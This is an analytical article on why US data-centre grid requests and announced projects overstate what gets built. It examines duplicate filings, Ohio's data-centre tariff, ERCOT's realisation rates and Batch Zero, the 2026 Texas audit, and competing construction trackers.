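If a successful request is assumed to be worth $20 million, one with a 1% chance of success has an expected gain of $200,000, twice the $100,000 fee. The $20 million is a reasonable assumption, as it is 0.4% of the roughly $5 billion a developer might spend on a 500 MW campus. The fee is also realistic. Knuhtsen and colleagues give $100,000 as the minimum study fee under the new rules in Texas, and Ohio has introduced fees of up to that amount.

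Now suppose the utility asks instead for a $5 million deposit, which the developer forfeits only if the project fails. Filing pays when

p × $20 million > (1 − p) × $5 million, or p > 20%

Unlike a flat fee, a deposit that is forfeited if the project fails costs the most, on average, for developers who are least likely to build. With a $5 million deposit, a developer with a 90% chance of success has an expected loss of $500,000. One with a 5% chance has an expected loss of $4.75 million, against an expected gain of only $1 million.

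The difference is greater when a developer can file in several places. Suppose a developer wants a single campus and has a 30% chance of getting power at each site, independently of the others. Each additional request is useful only if all the earlier ones fail, so it is worth less than the one before. At $100,000 a request, the developer should file twelve, since the twelfth is still worth about $119,000. With a $5 million deposit that the developer forfeits on every site it does not use, only two requests are worth filing. If each request were for 500 MW, the same campus would appear in the queues as 6 GW in the first case and 1 GW in the second.

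### Filing twice, banking land and selling power

Developers file requests for the same project in several places. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the practice routine, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026). Muir, in *‘Phantom’ data centres muddy forecasts for US power needs*, reports that developers approach several utilities in search of the cheapest power, and that some projects stay in the queue after they are no longer viable. Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the duplicate requests to a shortage of good sites and to queues that were cheap to enter and first-come, first-served.

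The duplication also affects customers. Latitude Media's *Phantom data centers are flooding the load queue* quotes Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, as saying that technology companies receive bids for the same project several times and take a while to notice.

This testimony all comes from people in or close to the industry, none of whom gives a count of duplicates. Utilities would struggle to produce one because, as Utility Dive reports, developers conceal their plans from competitors and potential local opponents. It is therefore well established that duplicates exist, but their share of the queue is mostly inferred. The totals suggest that the share is large. Reuters' *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026) found requests for more than 700 GW across parts of the Midwest, the Mid-Atlantic and the South, over ten times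 what the industry estimates all US data centres use now. In Texas alone, requests from large users rose from about 48 GW in 2023 to more than 474 GW. Projects without money or expertise also inflate these totals, so duplicates don't explain the whole excess.

Such requests can end up in official forecasts. In 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, published a preliminary forecast that peak demand could reach 367,790 MW by 2032, more than four times the record. State lawmakers had told it to include the figures utilities reported for large users. ERCOT said it expected less growth than the forecast showed, according to Utility Dive. The forecast also put the 2026 peak at 112,000 MW, while ERCOT's separate projection for that summer was between 90,500 and 98,000 MW.

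Companies that definitely intend to build also hold more sites than they will use. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe this land banking as the "baseline move" of hyperscalers and other leading operators. A company with several sites can drop one that meets opposition and continue elsewhere, often without publicly cancelling anything. Companies might also bank land to keep good sites away from competitors, but this motive is an inference from the models of rivalry.

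Other owners never plan to build and mean to sell the land instead. An energy executive at the data-centre operator Flexential, writing in Power Magazine, counts powered land among the most valuable assets in development, and Reuters describes landowners with access to power rushing to profit from it. The earlier calculation assumed a developer who wanted one campus and had little use for a second successful request. A developer who can sell spare connections should file wherever the chance of success exceeds 0.5%. The seller also profits whether or not the buyer builds. Some firms trade openly in powered land, but it is hard to tell how many requests come from people who mean to sell.

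Developers also announce projects to find partners they lack. A lender wants to see a tenant, and a tenant wants to know when power will be available. A utility or regulator may ask who will use the power before committing to build for it. A public announcement lets the developer make the first move at little expense. APR Energy, for example, invited partners when it announced its Texas campus.

In Pennsylvania, according to The Next Web, companies have proposed more than 100 data centres but applied for permits for only 20, and most of the others have neither power nor a customer. Many projects therefore become public before anyone has agreed to use them, but the reason isn't clear from these figures. Given developers' incentives, it is reasonable to guess that they hope to impress lenders in particular, but APR Energy's invitation did not mention lenders.

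### Honest announcements that come to nothing

A developer can announce a project sincerely and still not build it. In the first example above, the owner who waits intends to build if the finished building is worth 140, and will sensibly abandon the plan if it is worth 80. If 100 such owners each announce 100 MW, they will build, on average, 5 GW of the 10 GW announced. But if they all face the same market, they will build either all 10 GW or nothing, so the total will never be 5 GW.

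Ordinary obstacles have a similar effect. If a project needs power, permits, a tenant and financing, and has an independent 80% chance of securing each, it has only a 41% chance of securing all four. The developer could truthfully tell investors that each step will probably succeed. In reality the chances are linked, since a signed tenant makes financing easier and a refused permit may drive the tenant away, so the figure could be higher or lower.

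A developer that requests power at several sites can be sincere about each one, because it would build at whichever got power first. But a forecaster who adds up the announcements will count a campus at every site. The Next Web blames the inflated queues less on deliberate deception than on a process that lets developers keep several options open at little cost.

A developer is not acting in good faith if it leaves a dead project in the queue, or promises power within a year while knowing that the approvals will take longer. From outside, such a project can look the same as an honest one that is waiting for a tenant, because both may consist of a press release, a queue position and an empty field. For a forecast, the developer's intentions matter less than what it would lose by abandoning the project.

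## What happened when grid requests had to be backed by money

Before July 2025, a developer could hold a place in central Ohio's queue for power without paying the utility to study its request, so it would lose little money by abandoning the project. The utility, AEP Ohio, had stopped signing up new data centres in March 2023. It wanted to study the effects of an expected 30,000 MW of additional load, according to *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*, a summary by the law firm Vorys. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) attributes that load to 50 customers and compares it to three times New York City's peak demand. AEP Ohio's own total peak demand in recent years had been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW.

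In May 2024 AEP Ohio asked the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), for a tariff (a set of prices and conditions) that would apply only to large data centres. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and a manufacturers' group backed a rival proposal. PUCO (2025) adopted the version AEP Ohio had negotiated with the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others, and told the utility to start connecting data centres again.

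By February 2026 most of the queue had gone. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports these totals from the utility's letter to the commission:

| Stage | Data-centre load | Share of 30 GW |
|---|---|---|
| In the queue before the tariff | more than 30,000 MW | 100% |
| Requested a formal study (36 sites) | 13,022.7 MW | 43% |
| Signed contracts by February 2026 | 5,642 MW | 19% |

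The last row counts contracts for projects that AEP Ohio expects to be in service by 2030, so it is too early to calculate their realisation rate. The first row is also uncertain. *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), a presentation by AEP Ohio's parent company, American Electric Power, puts the queue at 38 GW, which would lower the signed share to 15%.

The 19% also leaves out the 12,219 MW that AEP Ohio already had under contract when the tariff took effect. If the 30 GW came on top of those contracts, as the phrase "additional load" suggests, customers have signed for about 17.9 GW out of 42.2 GW, or 42%. The best-prepared developers may well have signed first, so the remaining queue in 2025 was probably a poor sample of data-centre projects in general.

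### What a developer had to sign

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centres and expansions of 25 MW or more. A developer must own, lease or hold an option on a particular site, and must state how much power it will eventually need and how fast its demand will grow. It then pays for a study, which costs $10,000 for a request under 50 MW and $100,000 for one of 100 MW or more. Developers already in the queue had 45 days to pay or lose their place.

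The fee alone is unlikely to have driven away 17 GW. By the earlier calculation, $100,000 is worth paying for even a 1% chance of a connection worth $20 million. The requirement to control a specific site may have mattered more, because a developer without a site could not qualify however much it paid. Some developers may also have left because of the tariff's later terms, which they could read before paying.

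Once the study is finished, the developer has 60 days to sign two contracts. Under the letter of agreement, it must repay all of the utility's construction costs if it cancels the project or delays it by more than a year. Under the electric service agreement, it must pay for most of the capacity it reserved, whether or not it uses it. For a contract capacity C above 75 MW, the tariff's rule for the smallest demand that AEP Ohio will bill simplifies to:

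minimum billed demand = the smaller of C − 17.5 MW and 85% of C

A 500 MW campus therefore pays demand charges on at least 425 MW, even if it draws only 100 MW. Vorys gives the previous minimum as 65%, which would have been 325 MW.

The contract covers up to four years of growing demand, then eight years at full capacity. Contract capacity must be at least 50% of the final figure in the first year of growth, 65% in the second, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth. If the minimum charge follows those percentages, the minimum charges over a twelve-year contract add up to 10.85 years of charges at full capacity.

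The customer must provide a guarantee or collateral for half of that total when it signs, unless it has a strong credit rating and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. That half equals about 5.4 years of full minimum charges, which a hyperscaler can cover much more easily than a newcomer.

A customer can leave early by paying an exit fee of three years' minimum charges, but only after five years at full capacity. In a twelve-year contract, that is the end of year nine, when three years remain, so leaving then costs as much as paying the minimum charges until the contract ends.

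The tariff also makes it harder to profit from reselling power. A customer can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to 25% of its contract capacity to another data centre, but both sides must attest that no money changed hands beyond the costs of the transfer. A landowner could still sell the site or the company that holds the contract, but the buyer would have to be willing to take on the obligations too.

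### What the manufacturers dispute

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's Supreme Court, rejects AEP Ohio's account of how the tariff shrank the queue. Its president said that AEP had never used the 30,000 MW figure as a planning forecast and had given it only to the media, according to Evans in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*. The association had earlier called the load behind the commission's decision "overstated and double-counted". If the association is right, part of the fall reflects a starting figure that nobody should have taken seriously. But AEP Ohio did rely on that figure when it stopped accepting new data centres for over two years.

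The association has a stronger case against the second figure. In September 2025 AEP sent PJM, the regional grid operator, a forecast that included the Ohio projects whose developers had paid for a study:

13.0 GW × 85% = 11.1 GW

The 85% comes from the tariff's billing rule, which determines what a customer owes if it uses less power than it reserved. It is not an estimate of how much power data centres will use or how many will open. The association estimated that the method inflated the forecast by at least 3.3 GW, according to Utility Dive. This is about the difference between multiplying 13.0 GW by 85% and by 60%, which the association gives as the old minimum (13.0 GW × 25% ≈ 3.3 GW). The association also said that AEP allowed too little for projects that drop out.

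AEP's presentation supports that complaint. In it, AEP says it includes new load in its forecasts only when the customer has signed a contract, yet it counts the 13.0 GW from Ohio before any of those developers could sign one. AEP Ohio replied that it was changing its forecasts to count only signed load, and that the collateral would protect other customers if data centres used less power than expected. Five months after the forecast, developers had signed contracts for 5,642 MW, or 4.8 GW when multiplied by 85%. The forecast for these projects had therefore been more than twice what the contracts could support.

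AEP Ohio said in February that PJM would plan with the lower figure. The manufacturers replied that AEP had not yet lowered the figure it was giving PJM, and asked for an independent review.

Even the load under contract will take years to come online. In September, AEP forecast that large new users in AEP Ohio's area would eventually add 22,272 MW, but only 7,615 MW, about a third, by 2030. AEP Ohio now expects its 17,861 MW of contracts to come online by 2035. A forecast that counted all of it by 2030 would be much too high, even if every customer kept its contract.

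### How much of the Ohio queue was speculative

AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, which one of its directors called "tire kickers". The Buckeye Institute's *Data Center Tariff Undermines Ohio’s Competitive Edge* argues that neighbouring states are courting the same investors while Ohio debates "punitive tariffs". AEP Ohio wrote the tariff and the institute, a think tank, opposes it, so both have reasons to prefer their own explanation. The published totals do not identify the developers that left, so nobody can check where they went.

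Still, some of the dropped requests look more like real projects than others. Developers with 7.4 GW controlled a site and paid for a study but did not sign, either because they did not want twelve years of payments or because they could not raise the collateral. Another 17 GW had dropped out earlier. If all of the 7.4 GW were real projects that moved to other states, and all of the 17 GW were speculative, relocation would account for 30% of the fall. The true share could be lower, since $100,000 is a small stake for a speculator, or higher, since a serious company that disliked the terms had no reason to pay for a study.

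AEP's Texas business shows that developers were still looking for power. Its signed large loads rose from 13 GW in the autumn of 2025 to 36 GW the following February, Utility Dive reports, and AEP's finance chief said more than half of that load came from hyperscalers. The 23 GW increase is close to the 24 GW that left the Ohio queue, but this is weak evidence that projects moved from Ohio to Texas. Most of the Ohio load had left the queue by early September, and developers have other reasons to choose Texas.

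The same request can also be both a duplicate and a real project that left. If a developer wants one campus and files requests in both Ohio and Indiana, it will drop the Ohio request when it builds in Indiana. Ohio loses a real project, but the country still gets the campus. A forecast of national capacity should therefore exclude the Ohio request, as long as it counts the Indiana one.

### What Texas found when it checked earlier requests

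The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had to compare some earlier requests with what happened at the sites because state rules let a lot of uncertain load into its forecasts. A 2023 law required regulators to consider large users that had not yet signed a connection agreement. Under the rules that followed, a letter from an officer of the local utility attesting that the load is coming is enough evidence.

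Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, told ERCOT's board that utilities had raised their forecast of new data-centre load in 2030 from 29,614 MW to 77,965 MW in one year. The number of projects supported only by an officer's letter had risen from 92 to 281. Part of the increase came from more utilities responding to ERCOT's request for data, 17 compared with seven previously.

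The three executives proposed to discount the utilities' figures using ERCOT's own records:

- Data centres due to enter service in 2022–2024 had a load equal to 49.8% of what they had requested.
- Of the load that was due in 2024 and backed by an officer's letter, 55.4% was in service by February 2025.
- New large loads of all kinds due in 2022–2024 entered service about 220 days late on average. ERCOT rounded this down to a delay of 180 days in its forecast.

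Haesler (2025), in *2025 RTP Load Update*, gives ERCOT's example of a 100 MW data centre that has an officer's letter but no contract:

100 MW × 55.4% × 49.8% = 27.6 MW

ERCOT counted requests differently depending on the purpose. For planning transmission lines, it later removed the delay and counted contracted projects in full. It wanted a cautious forecast of income from the fee it charges on electricity, so there it assumed a full year's delay and cut the projects with letters to 20%. The table applies each method to a data centre that asks for 100 MW. The last row shows energy used over time, not peak demand.

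| Forecast in 2025 | Letter only | Signed contract | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities' own figures | 100 | 100 | none |
| ERCOT's adjusted forecast, April | 27.6 | 49.8 | 180 days |
| ERCOT's transmission planning, June | 27.6 | 100 | none |
| ERCOT's fee income | 10.0 | 49.8 | 365 days |

The same letter can therefore count as anything from 10 to 100 MW. Some of these differences are sensible, since building too few power lines and overestimating revenue are different mistakes. Forecasters who quote "ERCOT's forecast" should still say which one they mean.

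The 55.4% probably understates how much of the load eventually arrives, because some of the missing 44.6% was probably late and may have arrived since. A project due in December 2024 had only about two months to appear before ERCOT counted, and the average delay was more than seven months. The April forecast then delayed all the remaining load by another 180 days, which to some extent counted the same lateness twice.

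### Unbuilt data centres or half-used ones

ERCOT's 49.8% could result from data centres drawing less power than they requested, or from some never opening. If ten data centres each requested 100 MW, their combined load would be 49.8% of their requests whether all ten opened and drew 49.8 MW each or only five opened and drew 99.6 MW each. A forecaster should expect ten data centres with room to draw more later in the first case, but only five data centres in the second.

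The evidence mainly supports the first case. Vegas and colleagues write that data-centre "load was 49.8% of the requested amount", but that 55.4% of the officer-letter load "was in-service". The first phrase sounds like a measurement of power use and the second like a count of what had connected. ERCOT also multiplies the two percentages. If the 49.8% already included projects that never opened, multiplying would deduct many of them twice.

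The figure is also plausible for data centres that are running. Epoch AI estimates that a fully built campus uses 60–80% of its capacity on average, which would leave only a modest further shortfall to explain. Part of that shortfall could be because some of these sites had been open for a year or less and would still have been adding computers.

This is still an inference, because ERCOT did not say whether its calculation included data centres with no load. The multiplication may also have been a mistake. Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, who produced a ten-year forecast of data-centre demand for ERCOT, note that utilities and grid managers have had serious trouble making defensible forecasts of this kind. Until ERCOT publishes the projects behind the figure, it is safer to treat the 49.8% as a discount on electricity demand than as the share of data centres that get built.

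It is also a poor guide to the current queue, because developers who asked for power early enough to open in 2022–2024 mostly asked before the rush of speculative requests and before gigawatt campuses were common. The officer-letter figure is based on a single year of projects.

### Why 5.9 out of 445.8 is not a completion rate

A year after ERCOT adopted these discounts, the queue had grown far beyond anything they could correct. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports the position in April 2026, for large users of all kinds with requests up to 2033:

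| Stage | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT's review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to energise, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed running | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

The 1.3% of requested capacity running in April 2026 mainly reflects how fast the queue grew, so it doesn't show how much requested capacity gets built. Most of the 445.8 GW was not due yet, and developers had filed most of it too recently to have built anything. Even if they had finished all of the roughly 48 GW requested by 2023, the share running would have been only 11%.

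The two numbers also measure different things. The 5.9 GW adds up the highest consumption ERCOT has recorded at each site, according to its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), so a data centre built for 300 MW that has never drawn more than 150 MW counts as 150 MW. The total for requests includes each request at its full size.

Cancelled projects distort the ratio in the other direction, because they drop out of the total. ERCOT noted that some cancellations in February and early March had made the queue slightly smaller. If the most speculative half of the requests were cancelled, the share running would double even if nobody built anything.

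A proper completion rate would start with all projects due by a certain date, including any that developers later withdrew, and count how many had opened. ERCOT's 2025 adjustments came closer to this than its queue totals do.

Texas's separate queue for power plants shows a similar gap between requests and construction. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) lists 1,949 active requests to connect power plants and batteries at the end of June 2026, totalling about 463 GW. Wind and solar made up about 210 GW of that. Developers added almost 25 GW of wind and solar in the three years before April 2025, which ERCOT regards as a period of rapid growth. At that pace, they would need about 25 years to build the wind and solar in the queue. Most of these projects are therefore unlikely to open on the dates their developers requested, though the comparison does not show what share will be finished.

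### Senate Bill 6 and Batch Zero

Texas has since tried to screen requests before counting them. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, applies to users of 75 MW or more. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, it requires them to disclose information about their projects and to cut their power use in some circumstances. AEP's Texas utility now asks for proof of financial capability, money for construction, a study fee, site control and a list of overlapping requests. The list could expose duplicate requests that the study fee doesn't deter.

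By the first quarter of 2026, that utility alone had 41 GW of contracted load through 2030 that met the law's requirements. This is seven times the load ERCOT observed running in the whole state in April, so even under the law, the Texas pipeline remains far larger than what has been built so far. AEP says the timing depends on the resources available.

The next step was Batch Zero, which took effect on 11 July 2026. ERCOT had been studying large users one at a time, so each study could become outdated when another project joined the queue. It will now study the eligible projects together and work out how much power the grid can reliably supply to each in every year from 2028 to 2032.

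Projects fall into three groups. The first, base load, consists mostly of projects with finished studies, and ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) explains that these effectively keep the capacity they already have. The second, studied load, gets whatever the joint study allots it, which may be less than the developer wants. The rest must wait for a later batch. Developers of studied load must post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt. For a 500 MW campus that comes to $25 million, which is 250 times the largest study fee in Ohio.

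In June ERCOT (2026) expected 100 GW or more to qualify as base or studied load. By late July about twice as much appeared to be eligible:

| Preliminary status, 28 July 2026 | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, group not yet decided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded, no technical model submitted | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

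The roughly 205 GW that is eligible is still more than twice Texas's record peak demand, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast of what will be built. Projects eligible as base load average about 430 MW, while those eligible as studied load and those without a qualifying study average around 900 MW. The largest campuses tend to be at an earlier stage, so a forecast based on total gigawatts depends heavily on the least certain projects.

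### The realisation rate that Texas chose not to use

The utilities' figures implied a peak of 278,003 MW in 2029, but ERCOT could also seek to cut its forecast under a state rule that lets it ask for an adjustment based on "actual historical realization rates" or other independent evidence, as Texas Scorecard reports. On 18 May 2026 ERCOT offered the state's Public Utility Commission two options, described in *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026).

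One option was to take the data centres and other large computing loads that utilities had reported in 2025 and that were due to energise by 1 March 2026, and calculate how many had done so. The other was to use the projects that qualified for Batch Zero. ERCOT recommended the second option, and the commissioners agreed on 18 June, choosing the base load as the starting point. ERCOT's public notice gives no figure for the realisation rate, so the 2025 percentages remain the most recent published.

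ERCOT's reasons for favouring Batch Zero were that it would produce a transmission plan utilities could act on, and that the industry had examined its criteria more closely. Those are good reasons for planning power lines, but they do not make Batch Zero the better predictor. Batch Zero shows how far a project has advanced, whereas a realisation rate shows the share of projects that opened by the date utilities expected. On July's preliminary figures, the base load would be between 65 and 90 GW, and a forecaster would still want to know what fraction of such projects open on time.

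### The August 2026 audit

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres advancing through ERCOT's process. No further project could move forward until the audit was complete, and any project that failed to comply would lose its chance to connect to the grid, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026).

Until then ERCOT had relied heavily on signed declarations. A developer could attest, for example, that it had ordered equipment with long delivery times, hired a general contractor and confirmed who would use the power. ERCOT now plans to check such claims for projects that have not yet energised, and says developers could support them with documents such as purchase orders, delivery schedules and binding contracts (ERCOT, 2026). It will also inspect some sites due to energise soon. It will disqualify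 projects from Batch Zero if they fail these checks or their developers do not respond.

Some projects that fail will not have been speculative. Developers must supply technical models showing how their sites would behave on the grid. ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18% acceptable at first. A developer with a tenant and a finished building could still submit a bad model, and ERCOT gives developers 24 days to correct the problem.

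The audit has also delayed some of the most advanced projects. ERCOT stopped approving large data centres and cryptocurrency sites to receive power, which affected 17 projects that had completed every other step and were waiting to energise by the end of 2026. Their combined peak demand over five years would be 6,608 MW, more than all the large loads ERCOT had observed running in April. If they open in 2027, the delay will count as slippage caused by a state decision.

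On 3 September ERCOT told utilities which projects it had conditionally included in Batch Zero. Its announcement, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), gives no totals in gigawatts. A project can still lose its place if it fails the audit or does not correct its model. The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites* reports that the data-centre company received conditional base-load status for its existing 300 MW at Pecos. Another 300 MW on the same campus became studied load, so the company does not yet know how much of it the grid will supply, or when.

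ERCOT is due to report the results of its checks on 10 December 2026. The joint study is due by 9 April 2027, although ERCOT has warned that the audit may affect that date too.

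## What trackers of announced projects have found

Grid operators count requests for power, many of which developers never make public. Several research firms instead count announced projects and compare developers' promised opening dates with progress at the sites. The most widely quoted count comes from Sightline Climate, a market-research firm. Its founders, Zou and Taylor, explained in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that the firm renamed itself Currence in 2026.

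### Sightline's forecast for 2026

Sightline tracks data centres of more than 50 MW announced worldwide since January 2024. Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, put the total in February at 777 projects and 190 GW. About 140 of these projects, totalling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW or so showed no visible building work, although a large data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline predicted that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 would not open that year.

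Sightline's prediction is hard to reconcile with its construction figure. If 30–50% of the capacity is late, between 8 and 11.2 GW opens on time, but only 5 GW was under construction in February. Developers would have to start and finish another 3 to 6 GW in ten months. Sightline thought this possible only with "dramatic acceleration", according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If only the capacity already under construction opens on time, nearly 70% will be late. Either Sightline predicted too few delays or it missed some of the construction.

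Sightline based its range on what happened in 2025, but its accounts differ on whether 26% of capacity or 26% of projects was delayed. Wang writes that 26% of expected capacity slipped and that another 10% of projects moved their opening dates, and a press release from Sightline Climate (2026) repeats this. According to a passage from the full study quoted in OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026), 110 projects were due in 2025 and 26% of them were delayed. Latitude Media (2026), which interviewed Wang, also treats the 26% as a share of projects.

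It is safer to read the 26% as a share of projects than as a share of capacity. The total number of projects is given as 110, and "another 10% of projects" reads naturally only if the 26% also refers to projects. That would mean about 29 projects were late and another 11 had moved their dates, or 36% altogether. The share of capacity would be the same only if the late projects were of average size.

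Sightline's forecast still implies growth. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW opening in 2025, which Axios reports was a record. If half of the 16 GW due in 2026 slipped, the remaining 8 GW would be about a third more than the 2025 total.

### How "late" became "cancelled"

In February Sightline knew of only nine cancelled projects, about 1% of the number it was tracking. On the day Sightline published the forecast, Hiar (2026) wrote in *Data center construction delays grow* that about a third of the data centres due that year would be delayed "or may never be built at all". Hiar had some basis for this, because Wang had said that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. But Sightline's percentages measured delays, and it did not estimate how many of the delayed projects were dead.

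On 1 April Bloomberg published an article based on Sightline's figures for the United States, where developers had planned to open about 12 GW of capacity in 2026. Futurism (2026) summarised the article as finding that about half of the US data centres due that year faced "delays or outright cancellations", and added that projects not yet under construction would probably be cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the popular version of the claim to Bloomberg's article and to more strongly worded rewrites that several technology sites published within days.

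The figures kept circulating long after February. In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) presented them as a recent report by Currence, so readers could easily have mistaken them for new mid-year evidence. In October, WSOC TV's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026), which reported a rigging company's findings, carried a headline about why nearly half of "all planned projects" were delayed or cancelled. The headline presented Sightline's forecast for the 16 GW due in a single year as a fact about the whole pipeline, which is about twelve times as large in Sightline's data.

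Something similar had already happened to a finding by the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators. One of its analysts said that many proposals for sites over 100 MW had advanced quickly, while a similar number had stalled or made little progress. The article quoting him is titled *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* (Robb, 2026). The analyst expected an unprecedented increase in capacity over the next five years even if many of the giant projects failed.

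### What satellite images showed

SynMax, the satellite firm that measured building times in 2025, found that 40% of US projects due for completion in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), which reports a story in the Financial Times. SynMax looks for milestones at the sites, such as cleared land and foundations, then checks them against permits, company statements and interviews. At a ten-building Texas campus intended for Oracle and OpenAI and due in late 2026, images from early April showed work on only one building.

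OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy denied that their projects were late. They have a reason to reassure investors, but they also know their own contracts. A contract might require only one building by December, while the public date appears to cover the whole campus. The denials quoted by Tom's Hardware give no dates, so they can't show whether the projects are on schedule.

SynMax's 40% falls within Sightline's range of 30–50%, but the two firms define lateness differently. A project due in May 2026 that opens in October is late by SynMax's standard, but it doesn't count towards Sightline's prediction because it still opens in 2026. If a project due in November 2026 opens in January 2027, it counts towards Sightline's prediction but is not late by SynMax's standard.

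### Five gigawatts or sixty-six

The property firms' counts of capacity under construction differ from Sightline's, mostly because each firm includes different things. In the month that Sightline reported 5 GW, JLL's figure for North America was more than 35 GW (GlobeSt, 2026).

| Source | Under construction | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February 2026 | 5 GW | Large projects worldwide, announced since 2024 and due in 2026 |
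| CBRE, end of 2025 | 6 GW | Wholesale space in eight North American markets, due at any time |
| CBRE, mid-2026 | 7.5 GW | The same eight markets |
| JLL, February 2026 | Over 35 GW | Leased and owner-occupied space across North America, due at any time |
| JLL, mid-2026 | 66 GW | The same |

JLL and CBRE may be counting much the same construction in the markets they both cover, judging by their mid-2026 figures. JLL attributes 28 GW of its 66 GW to companies building for themselves, which leaves 38 GW for lease. It places 77% of all construction in "frontier" markets, outside the established centres. If the capacity for lease is split the same way, about 8.7 GW of it is in established markets, not far from CBRE's 7.5 GW.

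CBRE's figures are useful for following one set of markets over time. Capacity under construction there fell from 6.4 GW at the end of 2024 to 6 GW a year later, as Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) notes. CIO Dive (2026) calls this the first slowdown in six years, and quotes CBRE's research director as blaming construction delays mainly on power and electrical equipment. But the amount under construction can also fall because developers finish buildings faster than they start new ones:

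change in capacity under construction = starts − completions − cancellations

In the first half of 2026, the total under construction rose by about 1.5 GW, to a record. Tenants occupied another 1,456 MW while vacancy held steady at 1.4%, according to CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026). Developers must therefore have completed about 1.5 GW and, ignoring cancellations, started roughly 3 GW. The delays of late 2025 had not stopped them from starting new buildings, at least in these markets.

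### SemiAnalysis's reply

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline chose the wrong projects to count. They say its list is weighted towards large, well-publicised projects by untested developers, which are the most likely to be delayed, and misses much of what hyperscalers build. By SemiAnalysis's count, based partly on satellite images, the top two hyperscalers alone have more than 5 GW under construction for their own use, excluding what other developers are building for them.

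SemiAnalysis also argues that most of the 11 GW with no visible construction should never have been in a forecast for 2026, because a developer without equipment, financing or a grid agreement was not going to open within a year. It expects such projects to open in 2028 or later. If it is right, Sightline's figures mostly reflect developers' optimism and are weak evidence of whether serious projects are in trouble.

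As evidence, they cite changes over six months in their own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026. The forecast moved by about 1% for hyperscalers' own buildings and by less than 5% for leased capacity.

Sightline's choice of projects supports the criticism. The list covers only projects announced after January 2024, so any promised for 2026 had less than three years from announcement to opening. It leaves out projects with longer schedules, such as a campus announced in 2023 for 2026, even if they open on time. Wang also told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer companies.

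Experienced developers run late too. QTS, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, has announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. Latitude Media reports that about a quarter of this was still under construction in February 2026, even though QTS had promised to open it by the end of 2025. Sightline could check this easily because QTS, unusually, publishes the status of its projects. Amazon and Meta do not share their timelines, so some of their delays may never become public.

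The comparison with two hyperscalers is also inconclusive, because Sightline's 5 GW includes only capacity due in 2026, and Knuhtsen and colleagues do not say whether their figure has the same limit. If their figure includes buildings due in 2027 or 2028, it could exceed 5 GW even if Sightline missed nothing due in 2026.

The year's news barely changed SemiAnalysis's forecast, but the forecast could still be wrong. An overall change of 1% could also hide delays at several campuses if others were early. The article promotes a forecast that SemiAnalysis sells, and it dates from June, before the Texas audit held up 17 projects.

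A third database, from the research firm GlobalData, lists 583 data-centre projects announced in 2025. By June 2026, 526 of them (90%) had not reached construction, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026). That is no sign of failure so soon after the announcements. GlobalData rated 31 of the 526 as highly likely to go ahead, 387 as moderately likely and 108 as unlikely. These ratings are more informative than the share not yet started, but they are GlobalData's judgements, and most of the projects are rated moderately likely.

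### Ed Zitron's search for finished data centres

In May 2026 Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, argued in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, that companies had finished far less data-centre capacity than they claimed. He looked for recent projects that had opened and could confirm only six, totalling less than 160 MW. Microsoft said it had added about a gigawatt in each of two successive quarters, but Zitron could trace at most about 342 MW to its two best-known AI campuses. Microsoft did not answer his questions. He concluded that the whole industry was adding a few hundred megawatts of usable AI capacity a quarter, "if that", and that about two million Nvidia chips were sitting in warehouses.

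Zitron is right that companies' language can mislead. Amazon described its New Carlisle campus as fully operational in October 2025, when seven of 30 planned buildings were running. He also notes that the cloud company CoreWeave had 3.1 GW under contract but added only 260 MW of active power in the last quarter of 2025. However, that example counts against his conclusion, because one medium-sized company added 260 MW in a single quarter, compared with a worldwide average of about 1.5 GW a quarter in Sightline's total for 2025.

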